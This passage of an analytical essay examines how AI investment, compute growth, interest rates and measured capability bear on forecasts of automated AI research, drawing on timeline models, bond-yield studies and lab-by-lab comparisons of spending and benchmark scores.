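Slower growth in inputs, including slower hiring, therefore explains about a fifth of the delay. This suggests the model is only moderately sensitive to spending, but the size of the effect depends on how early the slowdown comes. The forecasters expected slower growth rather than a collapse in investment.

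How one extends the trend in time horizons matters more. Kokotajlo thought each doubling would probably come more easily than the last. When he assumed a plain exponential instead and kept the other settings the same, he got an automated coder in 2034, five years later than with easier doublings.

Since then, the forecasters have moved their dates earlier for reasons that have little to do with spending. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their main evidence was fast growth in measured time horizons and the success of coding agents.

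The latest update, from summer 2026, adds two other ways of setting the compute requirement. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the forecasters like best, extrapolates "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo estimates that the uplift is now 2, that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the automated coder would arrive in spring 2028.

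This short calculation depends only on time, so a cut in spending would not change its result. The full model also includes compute and an uplift that feeds back into research. With the uplift method and Kokotajlo's settings, its median is October 2027, with a 10% chance by November 2026 and a 90% chance by May 2031, according to figures a reader copied from the AI Futures Project's forecast page.

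The AI Futures Project has not updated its model's compute projections since December 2025, even though one of the forecasters now expects higher capex than he did then. The jump in hyperscalers' spending plans during 2026 therefore had no direct effect on these dates. The update did change the model so that a lab that discovers a better algorithm has to spend compute on training before it gets a better AI model, which makes a very fast acceleration less likely.

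### An eight-parameter model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa reduced the problem to eight in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. He wanted a model that is easier to understand and does not depend on time horizons, because one setting for how they grow could move the automated coder in the larger model from 2028 to 2049. In the notation used above for algorithms, his equations are:

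dA/dt ∝ (L ÷ (1 − f))^α · C^ζ · A^(1−β)

f = σ(v · ln(A · C ÷ H))

- L is the number of human researchers and C is compute. Both are projections that the forecaster supplies.
- f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. H is the effective compute at which f reaches one half.
- σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and v sets how quickly effective compute turns into automation.
- α and ζ are the returns to labor and compute, and β again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

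People work only on the tasks that AI cannot do. If AI can do half of the tasks, the same researchers can put twice as much effort into each remaining task, and if it can do 99%, they can put in 100 times as much. But Kwa assumes strongly diminishing returns to labor. In the middle of his ranges, the exponent is about 0.21 for labor (α) and 0.69 for compute (ζ), so a hundredfold increase in effective labor raises research output only 2.6-fold, while a tenfold increase in compute raises it 4.9-fold.

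Kwa assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, after which growth drops to twofold and declines gradually to 1.25-fold by 2058. He assumes that research staff double every year until 2029 and then grow by 10% a year. His median date for AI to be able to do 99% of AI research is in 2032. He calls the inputs educated guesses and varies each of them. The two that matter most are how quickly ideas get harder to find and how much extra effective compute it takes to automate more tasks.

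The published sensitivity tests don't cover slower compute growth, but the equations are simple enough to calculate its effect. Setting every parameter to the middle of its range gives early 2033, slightly later than Kwa's median. Only the path of compute varies in the table. "Half" again means half the logarithmic rate, so 2.6-fold growth becomes 1.6-fold and twofold becomes 1.4-fold.

| Path of compute | AI can do 99% of AI research |
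|---|---|
| 2.6-fold growth throughout | Early 2032 |
| Kwa's projection | Early 2033 |
| Half of Kwa's growth rate from 2029 | Late 2035 |
| Half of Kwa's growth rate from 2027 | 2038 |

In the last row, the wait from the start of 2027 almost doubles, from about six years to nearly twelve. That is close to the proportional slowdown in Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's rule, even though AI does nearly all the research by the end. The reason becomes clear from the long run of the model. Once AI can do almost every task, the growth rate of algorithms settles at:

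g_A = [α · g_L + (ζ + α·v) · g_C] ÷ (β − α·v)

With the middle values, this comes to about 0.4 times the growth rate of staff plus 1.3 times the growth rate of compute. AI researchers raise the level of progress and make it respond more strongly to compute, but they can't sustain the same percentage rate of progress without more compute.

If α·v were larger than β, the boost that better AI gives to research would outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and progress could accelerate with a fixed number of chips. Kwa's model excludes this outcome, because in his ranges α·v is never above 0.23 and β is never below 0.3. He meant the model to be conservative, but he still thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or someone deliberately slows it. His description of a wall includes slower growth in compute and staff around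 2030, so his confidence depends partly on continued spending.

### Do experiments hold research back?

These models treat spending differently largely because they make different assumptions about how far research labor can replace experimental compute. Suppose a lab suddenly has a million capable AI researchers and the same chips as before. Progress can speed up without new spending if labor can replace compute, but otherwise it still depends on how fast the lab can buy chips.

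Past experience partly supports the bottleneck view. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that pretraining algorithms improved only 1.5-fold a year for small models, compared with 2.5-fold at the frontier. If many improvements help only at large scale, small budgets will make them hard to find, however many researchers there are.

Cunningham and colleagues also try to measure the whole feedback loop, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. They calculate that progress could accelerate without more people or compute if each extra point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them suggest that the increase has been around 9% per point since the launch of coding agents, and this estimate has been rising.

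Even a strong feedback loop could fade. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a training process with two necessary parts, only one of which AI is good at improving. If each part uses half the compute and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the total compute needed falls by 45%. Making that part a thousand times as efficient would reduce the total by just under 50%. Progress would speed up for a while and then slow to the pace at which the other part improves.

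People who expect research to overcome the compute bottleneck reply that labs have chosen projects that suit their current mix of people and chips. Lifland expects that labs with vast amounts of AI labor would move toward research that needs less compute. An AI with excellent research taste would also waste fewer experiments. Lifland estimates that the best human researchers get about four times as much from each experiment as typical ones, so an AI at that level could greatly increase a lab's output with the same chips.

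There is some early evidence that AI is acquiring research taste. The AI Futures Project cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts, though only on tasks whose results are easy to check. On a more open-ended research task, METR saw Mythos 5 choose poor measures of success and prioritize the wrong information. In November, METR (2026) found the newer Mythos 5.2 substantially better than its predecessor on checkable tasks but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

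In 38% of the AI Futures Model's simulations, better research taste alone is enough to make each doubling of research speed come faster than the last once AI has taken over the research. But with median settings, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before, so a lab would still need more compute to keep up the pace. The statistical evidence on whether labor can replace compute is inconclusive. The recent jump in time horizons is consistent with either answer, because labs changed how they used their compute at the same time as AI began to help with research.

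The effect of a slowdown in spending growth may depend on when it happens. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), recorded in July, Kokotajlo gave the end of 2028 as his median for full automation of AI research. If he is right, a slowdown around 2028–2030 would come too late to delay that milestone much, though it could still slow later progress, since he also says that the speed of AI progress depends heavily on compute. On Kwa's dates, the slowdown would come before the milestone, and halving compute growth from 2029 would delay it by almost three years. Forecasters with later dates therefore have more reason to worry about whether spending growth will last.

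## Reading investment as a sign of what investors expect

AI spending can be evidence of what well-informed people expect, regardless of how much progress it produces. Sarma and colleagues argue for this reading by comparing the current boom with earlier ones. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were investing more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure in 2025. The most ambitious single project of the 1980s AI boom, a hand-built database of everyday knowledge called Cyc, received about $500 million over a decade. Companies can also lose billions if they build for a boom that never comes, whereas researchers lose nothing by giving a survey the wrong date for human-level AI.

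The comparison with Cyc exaggerates the difference, because it sets four companies' total spending against one project and ignores inflation. It is fairer to compare investment booms as shares of national output. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts the capital expenditure of the five hyperscalers at 1.2% of American GDP in 2025 and a forecast 2.4% in 2026. Telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5% in the late 1990s. The 2026 forecast is 1.6 times that peak, a much smaller gap than the factor of several hundred in the Cyc comparison. The companies also bear less of the risk than they did, because lenders and suppliers now carry part of it.

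### Three reasons for doubt

Sarma and colleagues themselves doubt that investment is independent evidence for what AI companies say, since the biggest spenders often make the boldest claims. Elon Musk, for example, predicted in an interview on May 18, 2026, that digital intelligence would exceed the sum of all human intelligence within five years. Two days later his company SpaceX, which owns xAI, filed to sell shares to the public. According to Wachter and Wachter, the filing put the potential market for its AI business at $26.5 trillion. If investors buy the shares because they believe Musk, and a forecaster then moves a timeline earlier because SpaceX raised so much money, the forecaster has mostly counted Musk's opinion again.

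Fear of a rival can also drive spending. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in a podcast interview that there will be an overbuild, because everyone has heard that AI needs more energy and compute and will race to get it. Wachter and Wachter cite a 1980 result by the economists Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz that competitors together invest too much when the winner of a research race takes most of the market. If five companies each expect to win 30% of a market that needs $1 trillion of data centers, and build for that share, together they build $1.5 trillion worth, even though each plan looks reasonable by itself.

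The last objection is that a handful of companies hold most of the capital and have few comparably attractive places to invest it. Wachter and Wachter estimate that the five hyperscalers' capex will equal almost 14% of American private fixed investment in 2026, up from 3% in 2022. Meta alone forecast about $135 billion for the year, and it would probably struggle to find another project that could absorb that much. Its decision suggests that its managers think AI is a better use of the cash than returning it to shareholders, which is a much weaker belief than that human-level AI is near. Five management teams are also a small sample of opinion, especially since they watch each other closely.

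### What the spending requires investors to believe

A company can earn back the cost of a data center through ordinary products, such as coding assistants, customer service and better-targeted advertising, so it can build one without expecting human-level AI.

Wachter and Wachter estimate how much improvement the spending does require. They assume that companies invest until the last dollar just earns its required return, and that the best amount of AI capital rises in proportion to the productivity of the AI sector. The capex of $155 billion in 2022 serves as the level that merely replaced worn-out equipment. If a quarter of the equipment wears out each year, the companies started with $620 billion of capital. Between 2024 and 2027 they will have invested about $2,452 billion, including an estimate for 2027. This has to pay for the larger stock of capital and for replacements:

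productivity gain = (2,452 ÷ 620 + 1 − 0.25) ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.25) ≈ 2.7

Managers therefore seem to believe that AI has made the sector about 2.7 times as productive. Even if each company expected to be the only survivor, the companies' individual spending would imply gains ranging from 2-fold (Amazon) to 6.1-fold (Oracle).

A 2.7-fold gain in one small sector is well short of transformative AI. If no further gains follow, it adds about 5% to GDP by 2030, and the AI sector grows from 3% to 8% of the economy. Wachter and Wachter also describe a "singularity" case, in which two more gains of the same size add 58% to GDP. They give this case a 25% probability because they assume a 50% chance of another gain in each of two years. They chose that 50% to represent maximum uncertainty and did not derive it from the investment data.

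The estimate also depends on managers being right. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* identifies this as the central assumption, but adds that the estimate may be too low if companies cannot get all the compute they want. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the boom appears in investment data but not yet in productivity data.

### How far a record figure should move a forecast

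Bayes' rule gives the size of the update. A forecaster multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by the chance of seeing the evidence if that possibility is true, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. The numbers below are only for illustration:

| Possibility | Probability before | Chance of record capex if true | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI soon | 25% | 90% | 33% |
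| Profitable but ordinary AI | 50% | 75% | 56% |
| AI that disappoints investors | 25% | 30% | 11% |

The record raises the probability of human-level AI soon by eight percentage points, mostly because it makes disappointment less likely. It only slightly favors human-level AI over ordinary AI, moving the odds from 1:2 to 1:1.7. A forecaster who had already ruled out disappointment, for instance because of the labs' revenue, would raise their probability of human-level AI soon from 33% to 38%.

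The chance of record capex under ordinary AI is the column that matters most. If it were 30% instead of 75%, the same record would raise the probability of human-level AI soon to 50%. Wachter and Wachter's calculation suggests that companies would spend this much on a merely useful technology. People who find the spending very persuasive may be tacitly assuming otherwise.

A forecaster can easily count the same evidence several times. If all five hyperscalers report record capex and the forecaster updates separately for each, the probability of human-level AI soon rises to 55%. That would be right only if the companies had made their spending decisions independently. There is also no reason to update on a record that the companies announced months earlier, or on the part of an increase that comes from higher memory prices.

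Spending in the early 2030s could be more informative. In Wachter and Wachter's model, yearly AI investment settles at about $440 billion after 2030 if there are no further jumps in productivity, $1.2 trillion after one and $3.2 trillion after two. Several years of spending above $1 trillion would therefore be hard to explain with ordinary AI, unless investors were still mistaken. By then, however, forecasters would have better evidence from the AI systems themselves.

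### Right about the technology, wrong about the date

Investors can be right that a technology will matter and still build for it too early. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies laid large amounts of fiber-optic cable to carry internet traffic. Wachter and Wachter cite this as a case where later demand did not justify the capacity. The internet did become central to the economy, but a forecast based on that spending would have predicted that the cables would fill up sooner than they did.

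A modest error in expected growth can cause this. Suppose a company expects traffic to double every year and builds enough capacity for eight times its present traffic, which it should fill in three years. If traffic grows by 50% a year instead, the network takes just over five years to fill. The company may go bankrupt in the meantime, even though traffic is growing very fast.

AI chip purchases are better evidence than cable purchases of when investors expect demand. Fiber can sit unused in the ground for decades, but a chip that lasts four years loses half its working life if demand arrives two years late. A company that buys chips must therefore expect to earn money from them soon. Buildings and power connections last much longer, so they are weaker evidence of timing. In either case, the buyer expects revenue, which may come from ordinary products.

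Wachter and Wachter think the American railroad boom is a closer match for AI investment than the telecom boom. The rail network grew from about 9,000 miles of track in 1850 to 254,000 in 1916. Companies abandoned about 63% of it, but only decades later, when cars and highways had taken over much of the traffic. Heavy investment looks much better timed in this comparison, so a forecaster's conclusion depends heavily on which boom seems most similar.

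### Interest rates as a forecast

Government bonds offer a signal less tied to AI companies, because their payments don't depend on any lab's success. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should rise if investors expect transformative AI. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect AI to kill everyone. With fewer savers, borrowers have to offer higher rates. In the simplest version:

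real interest rate = ρ + δ + γ · g

Here ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, g is the growth rate of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1, no extinction risk and growth of 2%, the rate is 3%. By Chow and colleagues' definition, transformative AI that goes well raises growth above 30% a year. If everyone were certain of such growth, the rate would be above 31%.

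Investors who think transformative AI is merely possible should demand much less. In both extreme cases, the repayment is worth almost nothing to the bondholder, who is either dead or so rich that it hardly matters. If the probability of this happening well before the bond matures in T years is p, the bond's price should fall by roughly the fraction p, which raises its yearly yield by:

extra yield ≈ −ln(1 − p) ÷ T

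| Probability of transformative AI or extinction before the bond matures | Extra yield, 10-year bond | Extra yield, 30-year bond |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 percentage points | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

The American 10-year real yield reached 2.4% in July 2026, its highest level in more than two years (Costa, 2026, *Macro Update*). Even if AI accounted for all of that yield, the formula would give only about a 21% chance of transformative AI or extinction within ten years. The 30-year real yield of 2.7% that Wachter and Wachter use would imply a chance of up to 56% within thirty years. Both figures are upper limits only if yields would not be negative without AI. AI probably accounts for a much smaller share of these yields, since Costa links the rise to government finances and war.

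Chow and colleagues support the theory with data on inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Higher real interest rates were followed by faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years, although they caution that this is only a correlation and that the data points overlap. They also found that real rates rise with growth expectations in surveys of professional forecasters. They prefer bonds to shares because AI's effect on share prices is ambiguous. Faster growth raises future profits, but higher interest rates make those profits worth less today.

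In a January 2023 post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or markets were badly underestimating it. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) also used interest rates and asset prices as evidence that investors did not expect transformative AI by 2043.

Markets could be wrong for a long time, because investors have little to gain by correcting them. An investor who bets on higher interest rates has to tie up money until other investors change their minds. If they do so only when transformative AI is about to arrive, the winnings may come too late to enjoy, or may matter little because everyone is becoming much richer.

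The theory is also disputed. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. If AI brings new goods as well as more of the old ones, for example, people may want to save for them, and rates need not rise. In a model by Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe assets falls to near zero (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, 2026). In Wachter and Wachter's model, with moderate risk aversion, long-run growth of about 7% raises the safe rate by only half a percentage point, because people also save more when the future is so uncertain.

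### Bond yields around model releases

Another approach is to check whether interest rates move when news about AI arrives, rather than whether they are high. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They measured the change in yields from several weeks before each release to several weeks after it. To see whether chance could explain the results, they repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. An earlier version of the paper, from 2025, covered only releases in 2023 and 2024.

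Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. With windows of 15 trading days on each side of a release, random dates would produce a result this strong about 4% of the time, after allowing for the number of bonds tested. With 30 days on each side, the figure is 13%.

Andrews and Farboodi then divided the releases by how forecasts changed on Metaculus, a public prediction site. The median date for general AI moved earlier at the time of 17 releases and later at the time of the other 13. The fall in yields was concentrated in the first group, where it was statistically significant with both windows.

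Chow and colleagues' theory predicts that yields will rise if a release brings transformative AI closer. Under a standard model, the fall in yields instead implies that each release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly probability of extinction or extreme abundance by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to about 1.5 points of growth or 3 points of probability. Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge that these changes are surprisingly large and discuss other explanations.

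Falling yields may not mean that investors expect lower growth. Maresca's explanation is that AI may make shareholders richer while people who hold safe bonds expect to lose income and therefore save more. Wealthy people may also save much of what they gain from AI, which would push rates down. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* proposes that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the price of insurance against an American default, which counts somewhat against this last explanation, but their data cannot settle the matter.

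The choice of models may matter more than the explanation. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, repeated the 2025 version of the study with 47 models, including 23 open models, whose weights anyone can download. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around releases of closed models but rose by about as much around releases of open ones, so the overall effect was close to zero. He also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus date earlier and those that moved it later. Andrews and Farboodi report that their results are similar when they add Meta and DeepSeek, two developers of open models, but Björkegren's addition was larger.

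Frequent releases make the effect of each one hard to isolate. Sixteen of the 30 dates fall in 2025, and a window of 30 trading days on each side covers about a quarter of a year, so a typical day that year falls in around four windows. The method separates the releases' effects by assuming that they are all the same size and add up. Other news can also distort the estimate. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4 four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. However, leaving out any single date does not change the results much.

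A forecaster has to choose a theory before turning these movements into a date. Under the formula above, a fall of 0.1 points in the 30-year yield means the chance of transformative AI or extinction within thirty years has dropped by two or three percentage points. In Maresca's model, the same fall could mean transformative AI has become more likely.

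## Checking spending against measured capability and weighing both

If spending is a good guide to AI progress, labs that spend more should usually have better models, and progress should speed up or slow down when spending does. Both predictions can be tested, but the tests are weak because they rely on a handful of labs and about four years of data.

### Do the biggest spenders have the best models?

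The table sets Epoch AI's estimates of each lab's compute in December 2025 beside the lab's best score that year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The last column shows how far each lab would trail OpenAI if compute were all that mattered. It assumes that effective compute at the frontier grows tenfold a year:

lag in years = ln(OpenAI's compute ÷ lab's compute) ÷ ln 10

| Lab | Compute | Best ECI score in 2025 | Lag implied by compute |
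|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million H100e | 152.0 (GPT-5.2) | None |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 154.0 (Gemini 3 Pro) | Half a month |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 149.9 (Claude Opus 4.5) | 2 months |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 132.7 (Llama 4 Maverick) | 3 months |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 147.4 (Grok 4) | 5 months |

Each lab ranks within one place of where its compute would put it, and a random order would match this well only about 7% of the time. But the uncertainty ranges of the top three scores overlap, so their order could easily be different.

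The implied lags are short because the leading labs are all advancing so fast. A lab with a third less compute than OpenAI needs only two months to reach OpenAI's current position, and a good idea or an earlier release date can easily make up two months. Comparing the leading labs is therefore weak evidence of how much compute matters over several years, when it grows tenfold or more.

Meta is the clear exception. Its Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, scored below o1-preview, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier. Timing explains some of the gap. Meta set up its Superintelligence Labs after Llama 4, so the chips in the table had not yet produced a model. Every row has this problem to some degree, since a lab's December chips can't have trained the models it released in the summer. But Meta had plenty of money in 2024 and early 2025 and still fell well behind.

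Anthropic, by contrast, did better than its spending would predict. Its cloud bill in 2025 was just over 40% of OpenAI's, which would imply a lag of about five months. Yet in November 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. According to *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in February that his company was spending somewhat less than some of its rivals. The article predicted that Anthropic would suffer for underestimating demand.

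Anthropic did pay more for compute, though it did not fall in the capability rankings. TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that the $9.9 billion compute bill for the third quarter included $5 billion for short-term capacity, which cost far more than the same compute under a multi-year contract. If the short-term capacity cost twice as much, the quarter's compute would have been worth $7.4 billion at normal prices. Compute use would then have grown by about 23% since the second quarter, while the bill grew by 65%.

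A forecaster who ranked the labs by their 2025 compute spending would have picked the wrong leader for late 2026. Growth in that spending would have been a better guide, because Anthropic's was rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Revenue growth would have been better still. Epoch AI found that Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year since passing $1 billion, against 3.4-fold for OpenAI, and projected that Anthropic could overtake OpenAI by mid-2026. It called this an aggressive way to forecast, since Anthropic's growth had already slowed to sevenfold a year. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) shows that Anthropic did overtake OpenAI, whose run-rate revenue was about $70 billion when counted the same way.

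### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The Chinese lab DeepSeek is the usual example of a company that achieved a lot with little money. SemiAnalysis finds that DeepSeek's V3 roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024, scoring 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5. In its technical report, DeepSeek estimated the training cost at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

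That figure covers only the official training run. DeepSeek said it excludes earlier research and experiments on model designs, algorithms and data, and it doesn't cover salaries either. If experiments took 90% of DeepSeek's research compute, as Epoch AI estimates they did at OpenAI in 2024, the total for research compute would be about $56 million. DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 chips, which would cost about $72 million to buy at $35,000 each, including servers.

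The cost of DeepSeek's training run itself was low but close to the trend. GPT-4 cost about $50 million to train in 2022. If algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability threefold every year, matching GPT-4 a little over two years later should have cost roughly $4 million. DeepSeek spent somewhat more than that, and its model was somewhat better than GPT-4.

DeepSeek was also trying to match models that OpenAI was no longer trying to make smarter. SemiAnalysis explains that OpenAI built GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to make GPT-4 cheaper and faster while it worked on a different kind of model. In the same month that DeepSeek released V3, OpenAI released the full version of o1, which scored 142 on the ECI, compared with 137 for an improved V3 from March 2025. DeepSeek's result is good evidence that any fixed level of ability soon becomes cheap to reach. But a forecast of when AI will first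 do something depends on the next level, and the result is poor evidence that reaching that level will be cheap too.

### The speed-up of 2024

Epoch AI finds that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024.

To test whether the change was real, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability. It fitted each curve to the data up to a given date, checked the curve's predictions for the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the test. For the ECI, the time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks, a pair of straight lines predicted best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.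 Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models.

The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that labs have not aimed their reinforcement learning at this sort of task. There was also only about a year of earlier data, too little to detect a modest change. The three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Progress on other work may not have sped up as much.

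Compute growth did not speed up by the same amount. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's fleet grew from 103,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. The fleet grew 3.7-fold in the first year and 4.5-fold in the second, a 15% increase in the logarithmic growth rate. Worldwide, the amount of new compute added each quarter was growing more slowly than in 2023. If the rate of progress were proportional to the logarithmic growth rate of compute, a 90% speed-up would have required compute growth to rise from threefold a year to about eightfold.

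Labs had instead changed how they used their compute. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. GPT-5 outscored GPT-4.5 by 13 points on the ECI, probably with less training compute. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI's newest post-training methods were not yet ready for a run as large as GPT-4.5, and that OpenAI could not wait because of competition. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next flagship to use more compute again.

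A forecaster who watched only spending in 2024 would have missed the most important change of the year. Spending still mattered, because OpenAI needed chips to discover that the new kind of training worked and then to expand it.

Part of the acceleration also reflects the slow period before it. On the ECI, the best score rose by only 1.5 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024. It then rose by 27 points between GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. If OpenAI was trying to make its models cheaper during the first period, that period is a misleading baseline.

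### The fall in OpenAI's loss

Cotra and Denain found the second apparent break in OpenAI's pretraining loss, which has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than before. OpenAI tested all 13 models in the data on the same sample of its own code.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the values. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Nearly all of the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 happened in 2026.

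There are four proposed explanations for the break. OpenAI may have put more compute into each run, found better methods, had AI systems do more of its research, or been catching up after a bad period. gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues for the last explanation in *gw's Shortform*, saying that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model behind the break, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems in early 2026, applied everything it had learned in the meantime, and then used chips it already had to train several larger models in quick succession.

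A rough calculation supports gw. If loss follows a simple power law in effective compute with an exponent of 0.05, cutting it from 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 37 times as much effective compute. Spread over the 3.7 years since GPT-4's release, that is less than threefold growth a year, well below the tenfold growth at the frontier as a whole. The exponent for OpenAI's code is unknown, but even at 0.02 the average would be about elevenfold a year, close to the normal trend. Over the whole period, then, OpenAI's pretraining has improved no faster than one would expect, so the slow progress before 2026 needs explaining at least as much as the fast progress since.

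Some of the slowness may be a measurement error. A model reads text in tokens, and its loss is an average per token. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures may not correct for GPT-4o's switch to a new set of tokens. If the new tokens are longer, there are fewer of them and each is harder to predict. With 10% fewer tokens, a model that predicts the code as well as before would have an 11% higher loss. This could hide progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but it could not explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokens again.

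AI-assisted research probably contributed too. Its contribution should grow as models improve, whereas a recovery ends once the lab has caught up. OpenAI expects more help from AI and says it could conceivably see an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. If loss goes back to falling slowly over OpenAI's next few models, the recovery explanation will look right.

Other labs' records would also help. Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan set beside OpenAI's, also falls over time. Mowshowitz warned that tokens, training data and methods differ between labs, so the levels of the two curves are not comparable. Changes in slope are easier to compare, and if several labs' curves change slope at the same time, one lab's earlier mistakes are unlikely to be the cause.

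No broad measure of ability has sped up sevenfold. One reason is that pretraining is only part of what makes a model capable. Suppose an index rises 15 points a year, 2 from pretraining and 13 from later training. If pretraining then contributes seven times as much, the index rises 27 points a year, only 80% faster. Tests can also hide a speed-up when the best models solve nearly all the tasks.

### Anthropic's speed-up

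METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was accelerating the company's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes the result. METR reviewed data on training compute, staffing and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

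The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when other labs' models are included. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. The estimate also depends a good deal on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that the public models alone fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the same pace before and after. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with both a jump at Mythos and a steeper line afterward, and got a slope 1.63 times the old one.

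nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of running comments begun that year, offers a simpler explanation for both breaks. The acceleration of 2024 was mostly OpenAI's, because OpenAI was first to apply reinforcement learning to reasoning on a large scale. Anthropic sped up by a similar factor in late 2025. If Anthropic had simply reached the same stage later, there would be no need to credit coding agents. The frontier as a whole has not sped up twice, as it should have if AI assistance had come on top of the earlier gain.

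Epoch AI's scores fit the first half of this argument. Dividing the gain in ECI points by the time between releases gives:

| Lab | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2 points a year (GPT-4 to GPT-4o, August 2024) | 13 points a year (o1-preview to GPT-5.2) |
| Anthropic | 11 points a year (Claude 2 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024) | 14 points a year (Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5) |

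OpenAI's pace changed sharply in 2024, while Anthropic's hardly changed. The older scores are imprecise (GPT-4's range runs from 115 to 133), so the exact rates mean little, but the difference between the two companies is large. This difference doesn't explain why Anthropic sped up when it did.

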